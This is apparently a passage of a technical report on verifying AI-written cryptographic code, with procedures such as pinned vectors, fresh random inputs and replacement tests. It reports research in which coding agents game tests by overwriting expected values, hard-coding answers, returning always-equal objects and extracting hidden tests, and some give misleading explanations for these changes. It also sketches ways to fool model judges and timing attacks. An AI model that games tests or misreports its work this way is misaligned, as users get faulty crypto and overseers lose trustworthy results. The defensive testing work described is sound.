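Using a single model makes the overlap in failures worse. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models for 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average, or 1.2 if each fails six of 30 tests. About 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such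 as the largest permitted values.

They also measured how much five programs gained by voting, as a share of what they would have gained if their failures had been independent:

| The five programs came from | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| The same model | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% |
| The same programming language | 37% |
| At least two languages | 44% |

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Asking the same model to write the code again "in a different way" therefore probably adds little protection. Nogueira and colleagues may overstate the overlap somewhat, because some tests are hard for every program, and most of the models they used are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

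It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. Models from the same developer also agreed more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident mistakes. All four models in that comparison wrongly answered the same six of 46 questions, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

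None of these studies tested cryptographic code, and they probably overstate the danger for it in one respect. The two coding studies count a shared failure whenever two programs fail the same test, even if their answers differ. Two faulty hash functions will almost always give different hashes unless they contain the same mistake, so comparing their outputs would reveal an error. But if both programs use Kyber's key generation, or both take 17-byte blocks in Poly1305, they will give the same wrong output every time.

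A second program from the same model is a reasonable check for slips but a poor one for misreadings. For a published algorithm, official test vectors catch most misreadings and take almost no effort to use. For a new scheme like Saarinen's, a better second program would come from another vendor's model, given the paper but not the first program. If the two programs disagree or the paper is unclear, a person who understands the scheme has to decide which answer is right.

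## How an AI system can pass without correct code

A coding agent usually works in a folder that holds both the code and its tests, and it can edit both. If someone tells it to make the tests pass, correcting the code is only one way to do so. Satisfying a test or score without doing the task behind it is called *reward hacking*. Known-answer tests leave room for four main kinds:

| What the agent does | Why the test passes | Would new vectors expose it? |
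|---|---|---|
| Replaces the expected value with the code's own output | The code and the test now contain the same error | Yes |
| Stores the answers for the test inputs | The code looks the answer up | Yes |
| Weakens or skips the test | Nothing checks the faulty part any more | Yes, with an intact harness |
| Calls an existing library | The library computes the right answer | No |

### Overwriting the expected value

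The faulty ChaCha20 quarter round, which rotates by 8 bits instead of 7, fails its known-answer test. An agent can now correct one digit in the code or replace eight digits in the test file. If it edits the test file, this happens:

| Stage | Code gives | Test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 9639f19d | cb1cf8ce | Fail |
| After the agent edits the test | 9639f19d | 9639f19d | Pass |
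| After a programmer corrects the rotation | cb1cf8ce | 9639f19d | Fail |

The last row is the worst because the test now rejects correct code. A programmer who trusts the test will think the correction broke the cipher and will put the 8 back. Another agent told to repair the failing test might do the same.

The code would still fail the published vector for the whole cipher, so the agent would have to overwrite that vector too. Many testing tools make this easy with a command that runs the code and saves all its current outputs as the new expected values. Go's accumulated test vectors are even easier to overwrite, because a single stored hash covers 10,000 rounds of ML-KEM.

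A reviewer who looks for 9639f19d in RFC 8439 will not find it. The edit itself should also raise suspicion, because a published vector for the same algorithm and input should change only if the publisher corrects it.

### Legitimate changes to expected values

Expected values sometimes have to change. A project that moves from NIST's 2023 draft of ML-KEM to the final standard needs new key-generation vectors, and a value that came from a faulty library needs correcting. If a programmer deliberately changes a file format, they also have to update the stored output in any test that only guards against accidental changes.

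In the ML-KEM example, the new expected values should come from NIST's file for the final standard, but an agent might instead run the updated code and save its outputs as the expected values. The agent's explanation ("updated vectors to the final standard") would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to ask where the values came from.

### Storing the answers

An agent can pass the tests without changing them by putting the expected outputs in its code. For ML-KEM-768, the expected outputs in NIST's public sample files take up only about 118 kilobytes. A program could look up each test input in a table and return the stored output without doing any of ML-KEM's arithmetic. It would fail as soon as somebody used it with new random numbers. A program that used the table for test inputs and a faulty implementation for everything else would be harder to notice, because two copies of it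 could still agree on a secret.

Tables are not suspicious in themselves. Many AES programs use a 256-entry table for one step of the cipher. Unlike a table of test inputs, it covers every byte that the step can receive.

Accumulated test vectors make this kind of cheating difficult, because nobody can recover the 40,000 outputs from their stored hash. To fill the table, the agent would already need correct ML-KEM code.

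Testers worried about stored answers long before AI systems wrote code. In *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, Mouha and Celi trace the Monte Carlo test to 1977, when NIST's predecessor published tests for the DES cipher. The fixed vectors exercised the cipher's internal tables. The Monte Carlo test added pseudorandom data to check that a manufacturer's device had not been "designed just to pass the [fixed] test set".

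### Weakening the test

An agent can weaken a test with a small edit. If it removes the ciphertext comparison from an ML-KEM test but keeps the shared secret comparison, code that leaves out the noise will pass. The agent can also mark a failing test as "skipped", or catch an error and carry on. Even NIST's server can't prevent all of this, because it tests only the capabilities that the client declares. An agent that fills in the declaration could leave out an operation that fails.

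Incorrect code can also pass if the harness performs a check that the code lacks. Mouha and Celi point out that NIST never sees the harness, so it is hard to know whether the harness or the cryptographic module rejected an invalid input. An agent could add the missing check on ML-KEM public keys to the harness and leave the module without it.

Agents have interfered with measurements in other kinds of programming. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which measures how much agents can speed up existing programs, lists cases in which agents used a shortcut to produce the expected answers. One agent also tampered with the output. Some of these programs appeared to run more than 100 times faster. When the researchers repeated the tasks under rules that forbade the shortcuts, the verified speed-ups were 1 to 13 times. The rules forbid agents to intercept the functions that print results, measure time or compare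 strings. In a cryptographic test, an agent that replaced the comparison function could make every output appear to match.

### Using somebody else's code

If the task is to implement SHA-256 in Python, an agent can write a function that calls Python's built-in SHA-256. The function will pass every test vector, including unpublished ones, because its outputs are correct.

For most applications, calling a well-tested library is better than writing new code, but it doesn't help a programmer who needs code for a chip that has no such library, or a second implementation to compare with the first. A differential test would then compare the library with itself, and both sides would have the same bugs. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild existing programs, therefore forbids them to wrap the original program or install it from a package manager.

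Agents can also copy an existing solution. NIST found this in tests with SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agents had internet access to install software, and some used it to look up the developers' fix. *AuraForge* (2026) measured how often this happens when the prompt forbids it. Across 26 combinations of agent and model, the agents found and used the reference implementation in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. In most cases, the agents found it in the project's version history.

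### ImpossibleBench: tests that only a cheat can pass

When an agent passes a test, it is often hard to tell whether it solved the problem or found a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by using tests that contradict the task. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require 7 not to be prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the written task where the two conflicted and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had disobeyed.

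ImpossibleBench alters tests in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change keeps the right value and adds a second test that requires a different answer for the same input. Both changes were applied to the tests for 349 bug reports from SWE-bench and 103 contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. For the bug reports, the developers' own fixes were checked to make sure they failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts.

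With one-off changes to the bug-report tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48% and o3 passed 39%. On the contest problems, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. The agents had no editing tools for the contest problems, which may explain part of the difference.

On the conflicting bug-report tests, the Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. One Django test required an error code to equal both "custom code" and "wrong code". GPT-5 first wrote a correct solution and noted that the test was flawed. After five failed attempts, it created a type of object that counted as equal to any text, and the test passed. A Python implementation of ChaCha20 could return a similar object instead of its output and pass every known-answer test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dealt with another contradictory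 test by counting the calls to a function and returning a different answer on the second call.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. In a separate experiment, the agent could end the task by asking for human help. The results for the conflicting tests were:

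| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Contest problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | Bug reports | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Bug reports | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | Bug reports | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | Bug reports | o3 | 49% | 12% |

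The prompt made a huge difference on short problems but only a small one on large projects, so an instruction such as "do not change the test vectors" is worth including but is not a reliable safeguard. The option to ask for help worked much better for the OpenAI models but did little for Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests from the agents cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this loss and stopped the agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

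These rates probably overstate how often an agent would cheat on a correct test vector, because the agent in the experiment had no honest way to pass. With a correct vector, it can pass by fixing the code. But an agent that has failed to find the bug after several attempts is in much the same position as the one in the experiment. Allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting bug-report tests from 33% to 38%.

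### Mistakes and intent

Transcripts in the conference version of *ImpossibleBench* show that cheating can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug, ran the tests and correctly concluded that one of them was wrong. It reversed that test's condition and said so in its summary. The edit violated the instructions but left both the code and the test correct.

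In a less clear case, the task was to make Django use a setting called "database" instead of the outdated "db". Claude Opus 4.1 first gave "database" priority, as the task required. When the altered test failed, it gave priority to "db" and explained the change as backward compatibility. A second model that reviewed the transcript for cheating accepted the explanation. The researchers could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.1 had misunderstood the task or made up the reason. A faulty test can also push an agent towards cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes a problem with many valid answers whose test accepts only one.

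An agent whose SHA3-256 code fails its test vectors might conclude that the vectors come from the original Keccak and replace them. It could be right, wrong in good faith, or looking for an excuse, and its explanation might be the same in all three cases. A programmer deciding whether to use the code needs to know only whether the new vectors are correct, though the agent's intent matters to researchers who study how models behave.

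### SpecBench: visible and held-out tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues looked for shortcuts in larger programs. They set 30 tasks, from a small data parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which the agent could run as often as it liked. A second set of tests was *held out*, meaning that the agent never saw it. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests join two tables or group the results, and a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is

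gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The researchers ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Nearly all the pass rates on visible tests were close to 100%, but the rates on held-out tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two rates was 21 percentage points for tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks of over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide. A single cipher such as ChaCha20 takes a few hundred lines at most, which puts it at the small end.

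The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler on the same machine, and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" hashed the program it received, looked up the hash and produced instructions that printed the stored answer. This compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

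Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run kept the version with the best visible score, so it chose the table over the compiler. An implementer runs the same risk by asking an agent for ten versions of a cipher and keeping the one that passes the most visible vectors.

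### Does the gap measure cheating or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap" and treat any gap above zero as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests. But the agent may just have written an incomplete program, in the same way that a student who can do every exercise in the textbook but fails an exam that combines them has not necessarily cheated.

Much of Zhao and colleagues' own evidence supports the objection. In one database program, each feature worked alone but lost information when a query combined several. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. They say this was not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare overall.

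SpecBench also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. Its developers had not used SpecBench's tests, so the model could not have tailored the program to them. The compiler still scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs. Similarly, an ECDSA verifier without a range check passes every test with a valid signature but can accept invalid ones.

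The gap can also be too small. A program that fails everything has a gap of zero.

The researchers answer that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. Failures on the held-out tests therefore show that the programs were faulty, but not why. The gap between the two sets of results is best read as measuring how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason. That measure is still useful to someone who has only the visible results.

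The distinction also helps to explain why more capable models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* but generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*. The newer Claude models were an exception, cheating less in *ImpossibleBench* than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A better programmer leaves less work unfinished, which reduces the *SpecBench* gap, but skill doesn't help anyone pass an impossible test honestly. Neither result is a reason to assume that stronger models will stop cheating.

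### GPT-5.6 Sol

Evidence on a newer model comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In June 2026, it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

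| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An agent that obtained ML-KEM vectors in either way could store the answers while the tester still believed they were secret.

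METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids, and it doesn't require proof of intent. METR warns that the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated on some tasks and made up some research results.

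### Cases in cryptographic code

All these experiments concern general programming, although SpecBench includes one cryptographic task, with 24 visible and 57 held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss its results separately. There appears to be no published case of an AI agent overwriting or memorising test vectors for a cryptographic algorithm. Studies of AI-written cryptographic code have looked for other things. Manolov and colleagues counted vulnerabilities, and *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) checked whether the code compiled and whether it was secure.

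When Valsorda asked Claude Code to find out why his ML-DSA signing code never finished, he also told it to get the tests to pass. It corrected the two wrong constants and then stopped, although the tests still failed because of the other bug. It could have made them pass by changing the stored signature, but he doesn't report that it did. This is weak evidence that AI systems don't always take such shortcuts, because it comes from a single session with an expert who would probably have noticed the change.

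The lack of published cases is weak evidence that cheating is rare, because an agent that overwrites a vector leaves a passing test and a program that appears to work. Agents also have plenty of opportunity to cheat, since published vectors and working libraries are available for every common algorithm. But anyone can compare a project's vectors with the official files, which is impossible for most software tests. A researcher could easily set up an experiment like *ImpossibleBench* for cryptography by changing one digit of a published vector, giving the agent the standard, and checking whether it reports the conflict or makes the test pass.

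## Keeping the expected values out of the implementer's reach

Testing laboratories kept the expected outputs from vendors long before AI systems wrote code. *The Random Number Generator Validation System (RNGVS)* (Bassham and Keller, 2005) describes the procedure for random number generators. The laboratory created a request file with only the inputs and an answer file with the inputs and the correct outputs. It sent the vendor only the request file. The vendor ran its code and returned the outputs, which the laboratory compared with the answer file.

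Bassham and Keller add that these tests look for accidental errors and are "not designed to detect intentional attempts to misrepresent conformance". Coding agents have edited tests and stored answers in other kinds of programming, so a tester who relies on them needs a stricter procedure:

| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the vectors from the publisher | Expected values that came from the code under test | Errors in the publisher's file, or a file for the wrong version |
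| 2. Pin the file's digest | Unnoticed changes to the file | An implementer who can change the digest too |
| 3. Keep the vectors and harness where the implementer can't write | Overwritten values and weakened tests | Answers that the implementer can read and store |
| 4. Freeze the code | Changes that suit the code to the new inputs | Faults already in the code |
| 5. Draw new inputs | Stored answers | Faults on rare inputs, and borrowed code |
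| 6. Get the answers from an independent oracle | Expected values that repeat the code's mistakes | Mistakes that the oracle shares |
| 7. Run the test in a clean environment | Use of answers or libraries left on the machine | Library code copied into the program |
| 8. Record every case | Skipped tests and hidden crashes | A harness that gives wrong verdicts |

### Protecting the published vectors

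The tester should download the test vector file personally, because an agent could save an altered copy before anyone computes a digest. The tester then stores the file's SHA-256 digest, as Frost did for NIST's ML-KEM files. Before each run, the harness recomputes the digest and stops if it differs from the stored one. If an agent replaced the expected value cb1cf8ce with the output of its faulty quarter round, the digests would no longer match. If the code under test implements SHA-256, the harness needs to compute the digest with a different implementation.

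A Git commit identifier also works as a digest, because Git computes it from the contents of the files. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, pinned its reference code by commit identifier rather than version name, because a project can later attach the same name to different code.

Pinning achieves little if the agent can edit the stored digest, because it could change the vector and the digest together. The vectors, digests and harness therefore belong in a separate repository or on a machine that the agent's account can't write to.

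The code under test should run as a separate program that receives an input and returns bytes, and the harness should compare those bytes with the expected values. Otherwise the code could replace the comparison function, or return an object that counts as equal to anything, as GPT-5 did in *ImpossibleBench*.

The harness should do as little as possible beyond that. Ma and colleagues had to write test pages for some of the libraries in their study, and one page supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked. When they removed it, the library's score fell from 170 to 148 out of 222.

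### Testing on new inputs

The tester freezes the code by recording the program's commit identifier and the exact version of every dependency. The tester draws a random seed and expands it into test inputs only after this step, because an agent that knew the seed earlier could work out the inputs and store the answers. The tester keeps the seed so that others can repeat the test.

A tester can easily adapt Valsorda's accumulated ML-KEM test by starting it from a new random seed instead of an empty input. One comparison then covers 10,000 rounds that nobody has run before. The tester has to compute the new final hash with an independent library.

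A set of new inputs provides an independent check only once, because an agent that has seen the results can adjust the code to fit them. Choosing the best of several versions by their results also uses up the set, so the chosen version needs to be tested on a new one.

The oracle can be NIST's Demo server or an established library that the implementer's code doesn't use. Running the inputs through two such libraries takes little extra effort and may expose a mistake in one of them. If the tester uses a server, the agent should not operate the client. The protocol Fussell describes lets a client request the expected values for failed cases and upload a second set of responses before the vectors expire. It doesn't seem to forbid doing both with the same vectors, so an agent could copy the answers into its second attempt. NIST may block this on its own servers, but anyone who builds a server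 from the specification should check whether theirs does.

For the test, the tester copies the frozen code into a new environment without vectors, project history or a network connection. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which tests agents that write video games, also runs its tests on a copy of the finished program. The agent's working environment needs similar restrictions, because agents have found answers inside their test environments. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that one model's score on real bug reports fell from 87% to 73% once it could not access the project history and most of the internet. Jain's environment still let agents install software from approved package registries. That exception would be too permissive for cryptography, because registries also offer finished cryptographic libraries.

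Every case needs a recorded result, even if the code crashes or doesn't support the operation. Ma and colleagues checked that no scoring run had skipped tests or stopped early, since an incomplete run can inflate the score.

The tester should also try the harness on programs whose correct verdict is already known. *GameLogicBench* (2026), another benchmark based on games, requires four kinds for each task. For ChaCha20, they could be:

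| Kind of program | Example for ChaCha20 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proper solution | An established library | Pass |
| Naive solution | Code that returns the plaintext unchanged | Fail |
| Versions with a single fault | Code that rotates by 8 bits instead of 7 | Fail |
| Altered version with the same behaviour | Correct code with its steps arranged differently | Pass |

The altered version guards against a harness that rejects correct code because of how it is written. In *GameLogicBench*, a second agent then repeats these checks without relying on the reported results.

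### The odds of guessing

New inputs work especially well in cryptography because the answers are hard to guess. A Poly1305 tag is 128 bits long, so code that returns a random tag is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. In much other programming, a useless program can get many answers right. For example, a function that always returns "not prime" is correct for about 92% of the numbers below a million.

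The inputs have to be random. A Poly1305 key of all zeros gives a tag of all zeros for every message, so code that always returned zeros would pass a test with that key.

Tests with an accept-or-reject verdict are much weaker. If each verdict is equally likely to be "accept" or "reject", a program that guesses gets k of them right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. It would take 128 such verdicts to match a single Poly1305 tag. The odds are worse still if the verdicts follow a pattern:

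| Test | Chance of passing without doing the work |
|---|---|
| One 128-bit tag | 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| 10 verdicts, each equally likely to be "accept" or "reject" | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 verdicts, if the guesser knows that exactly five are "accept" | 1 in 252 |
| 10 verdicts, each with a 90% chance of being "reject", if the code always rejects | 35% |

Feedback also reveals more in these tests. An agent that learns which of its ten verdicts were wrong can reverse those and get all ten right on the next attempt. Learning that a tag was wrong rules out only one of 2¹²⁸ possible values.

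The tester can make guessing harder by using more cases, drawing new ones for each attempt and reporting only whether the whole set passed. Valid and invalid inputs should also look alike. If every invalid signature in a set has the wrong length, code that checks only the length will pass. ML-KEM's decapsulation tests avoid the problem because the expected output for an altered ciphertext is a 32-byte value that nobody could guess.

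### What new inputs cannot reveal

Drawing new inputs is still unlikely to catch a rare fault. If a fault affects one input in 2³², testing 10,000 new inputs every night for a year has only about a 0.09% chance of triggering it. Vectors aimed at known mistakes, such as Wycheproof's, are therefore still necessary.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find by testing. Somebody could write a cipher that works correctly unless the message begins with one particular 16-byte string, in which case it reveals the key. A random message has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of triggering this, as small as the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag.

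New inputs can't reveal borrowed code either. NIST's validation has the same limitation, since NIST describes its testing as "entirely black-box".

### Held-out tests, edit detection and model judges

*EvilGenie* compared three ways of catching agents that game their tests. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each tried 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where they could edit both the solution and the tests. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. They also checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and asked language models to judge the finished solutions. People then reviewed the solutions that these methods had flagged:

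| Method | What it flagged | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 solutions: 7 cases of reward hacking, 3 shortcuts and 4 honest mistakes | 3 shortcuts and 3 hard-coded solutions that passed every test |
| Edit detection | 1 edited test script and 5 or 6 deleted ones, all from Gemini and all with correct solutions | Every hard-coded solution |
| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude Code only) | 3 solutions wrongly, along with most of the real cases | 2 of 12 real cases |

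A "shortcut" here is a method that works for many inputs but not all, such as solving small cases properly and always answering 0 for large ones. GPT-5's two misses were both on a problem with an incorrect test, which the judge could not see. On problems with correct tests, GPT-5 missed nothing that the reviewers knew of.

The held-out tests in *EvilGenie* added little because they were drawn at random from the same pool as the tests the agents could see. If 0 is the right answer for most large inputs in the visible tests, it is probably right for most of those in the held-out tests too. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, the held-out tests combined features that the visible tests had checked separately, and they exposed large gaps. *EvilGenie* also had few cases to catch, since only about 1% of the solutions to problems with sound tests involved hard-coded answers.

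Held-out tests should work better in cryptography, because no simple shortcut produces the right hash for most inputs. They can still miss rare faults, however, because a second random sample is no more likely than the first to include an input that triggers them.

A model judge is a useful addition because it reads the code and could notice a table of stored answers or a call to an existing library, which are hard to see from test results. Its success in *EvilGenie* may not carry over to a large cryptographic library, because contest solutions are short and other researchers have had less success with bigger programs. Text in the code could also mislead the judge, such as a comment with instructions to approve the solution. Edit detection is exact and takes little compute, but it can't distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones, so a detected edit is best treated as a reason to look more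 closely.

### Checking that the delivered code computes the answers

Even hidden tests may not exercise the code that the user asked for. Ma and colleagues asked two agents to rebuild a web component, a table with sortable rows, as a reusable library. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the 222 tests as often as they liked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

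The tests needed a working web page, so the agents also had to write a demonstration page that used the library. In seven of the 12 runs, the page did some of the library's work itself. For example, it might sort rows with its own code while the library's sorting code was missing or unused. All seven runs scored 221 or 222. Four other runs scored 222 with pages that used the library properly, so the scores were no guide to whether a page did so. One agent said it had finished the components, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

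Ma and colleagues confirmed which library code was unused by replacing it. They emptied a function so that it did nothing, left its name and inputs unchanged so that the program still compiled, and reran the tests for that feature:

| Agent and feature | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, column resizing | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, column resizing | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
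| Claude Opus 4.7, keyboard navigation | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| GPT-5.5, keyboard navigation | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

GPT-5.5's resizing function made no difference because the page did the resizing. The same was true of all 12 features whose library code had appeared unused. The study covers one task and two agents, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Ma and colleagues don't call it cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents passed them.

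A *mock*, a stand-in for a real component during a test, can have a similar effect. If a mock replaces the cipher, the test passes whatever the cipher does. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% for other programmers.

A tester can use the replacement test on cryptographic code as follows:

1. In a copy of the project, replace the body of the delivered function with code that returns zeros of the right length.
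2. Run the vectors. Every test with a non-zero expected value should fail. If one passes, the answer is coming from somewhere else.
3. Restore the function, disable the other cryptographic libraries in the environment, and run the vectors again. Every test should now pass.

The last step exposes a SHA-256 function that just calls Python's built-in version. For signature verification, the replacement should return "false", and the tests to watch are those with valid signatures. None of this detects an agent that has copied a library's source code into its own file. To catch that, somebody has to compare the file with the library or read the code.

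### The costs of secrecy and control

Published vectors can't be kept secret from a language model. RFC 8439 has been online since 2018 and NIST's sample files are on GitHub, so models have probably seen both in training. A model may reproduce short, often-quoted vectors from memory, even without network access. It is less likely to remember all of NIST's ML-KEM-768 outputs, though it is unclear how much current models can recall. New random inputs avoid the problem because their expected outputs did not exist when the model was trained.

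Hiding all the tests makes the work harder, as *ImpossibleBench* also found. In the six runs where Ma and colleagues gave the agents no tests, every agent built a real library but scored only 148 to 189 out of 222. The agents wrote their own tests, but these did not cover how a user would interact with the table.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use published vectors and intermediate values while it writes the code, and to keep new inputs for the final check. If the code fails that check, the tester can hand over the failing vector for debugging and draw a new set for the next attempt. ACVP similarly lets a client request a sample session, in which the server supplies all the expected values. Fussell's example marks such a session as ineligible for validation.

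Protecting files also slows down legitimate corrections. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, 23% of agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits, so a ban on adding or editing test files would block a lot of ordinary work. Agents can add their own tests as long as a second person approves any change to the published vectors, their digests or the harness.

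The approver should be someone who neither wrote the code nor asked the agent to write it. When a project moves from the 2023 draft of ML-KEM to the final standard, the approver can download NIST's new file, compute its digest and compare it with the proposed one in a few minutes. If a new algorithm has no published vectors, the approver has to recompute the value with an independent program, which is more work.

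## What passing the vectors does not show

A known-answer test compares outputs, so it can't detect a fault that leaves them unchanged. According to Frost, NIST's test specification for ML-KEM lists requirements that the server does not test, including *zeroization* (erasing secrets from memory) and the strength of the random number generator. Frost's replay of the vectors also did not cover timing or how applications use the libraries. All of these need other kinds of tests, as do repeated nonces and memory errors.

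### Timing

Code that always gives the right answer can still reveal a secret through the time it takes. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte Poly1305 tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference. It passes every vector because it accepts correct tags and rejects wrong ones. The correct tag in RFC 8439's example begins with the byte a8, so a forged tag that begins with a8 takes slightly longer to reject than one that begins with any other byte. An attacker who keeps resending the same message with different tags can find the first byte in at most 256 tries, then move on to the second. Finding the whole tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries instead of about 2¹²⁸, although the attacker has to repeat each one to average out random delays.

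ML-KEM decapsulation has a similar weak point where the code compares the received ciphertext with the one it gets by re-encrypting the decrypted message. If a mismatch changes the running time, an attacker learns that the code rejected the ciphertext, which implicit rejection is meant to hide.

A tester can time the function many thousands of times on two groups of inputs, such as tags that are wrong in the first byte and tags that are wrong in the last, and check whether the times differ. A tester can also use a tool that marks the key as secret, tracks it through the running program and reports every branch or memory address that depends on it. Both methods have to use the compiled program, because a compiler can turn constant-time source code into instructions that branch.

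### Randomness and leftover secrets

Vectors supply the random numbers, so they can't show where the code gets them in normal use. Hansen (2026), in *What do LLMs mean for GnuPG?*, gives an example from the mailing list of the encryption program GnuPG. He had asked Claude to rewrite the password generator pwgen in Rust. Claude wrote its own *linear feedback shift register*, which makes each new bit by XORing some of the earlier ones. The output looks random, but every bit is a known combination of the starting bits. An attacker who sees 32 output bits from a 32-bit register can usually calculate all the later ones.

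Statistical tests can catch a crude fault, such as too many zeros, but they can't show that the numbers are unpredictable. The SHA-256 hashes of 1, 2, 3 and so on would do well in such tests, and anybody can compute them. Somebody therefore has to trace the random bytes back to their source, which should normally be the operating system's generator. Automated tests can then check how the code uses that generator. One test intercepts the requests for random bytes, as SUPERCOP does, and checks that the code requests the right number and uses all of them. Another makes the generator fail and checks that the program stops instead of continuing with zeros.

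A program should also overwrite a key it no longer needs, because a later bug or crash report could expose whatever is still in memory. A compiler may remove the overwriting step, since the program never reads that memory again. In Hansen's own password generator, the step came at the end of the main function, so an earlier crash would have skipped it. Claude pointed this out when he asked it to review his code, and found a temporary variable that the program never wiped.

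Bachmeyer (2026) replied in the same thread that this hardly matters in a program that exits at once, because the operating system clears its memory before another program can use it. It matters more in a server that runs for months. Hansen accepted the point but still thought wiping was a good habit. A tester can check for leftover secrets by running the compiled program with a distinctive key and searching its memory for those bytes, including after a deliberate crash halfway through.

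### Repeated nonces

ChaCha20 needs a new nonce for every message under the same key. If a program uses a nonce twice, both messages get the same keystream K, which cancels out when an attacker XORs the two ciphertexts:

C₁ ^ C₂ = (P₁ ^ K) ^ (P₂ ^ K) = P₁ ^ P₂

In the RFC's example, the plaintext begins with L (4c), the keystream with 22 and the ciphertext with 6e. If a second message under the same nonce begins with G (47), its ciphertext begins with 47 ^ 22 = 65. An attacker can compute 6e ^ 65 = 0b and, by guessing that the first message begins with L, recover 4c ^ 0b = 47, which is G. With ChaCha20-Poly1305, a repeated nonce can also let the attacker forge tags.

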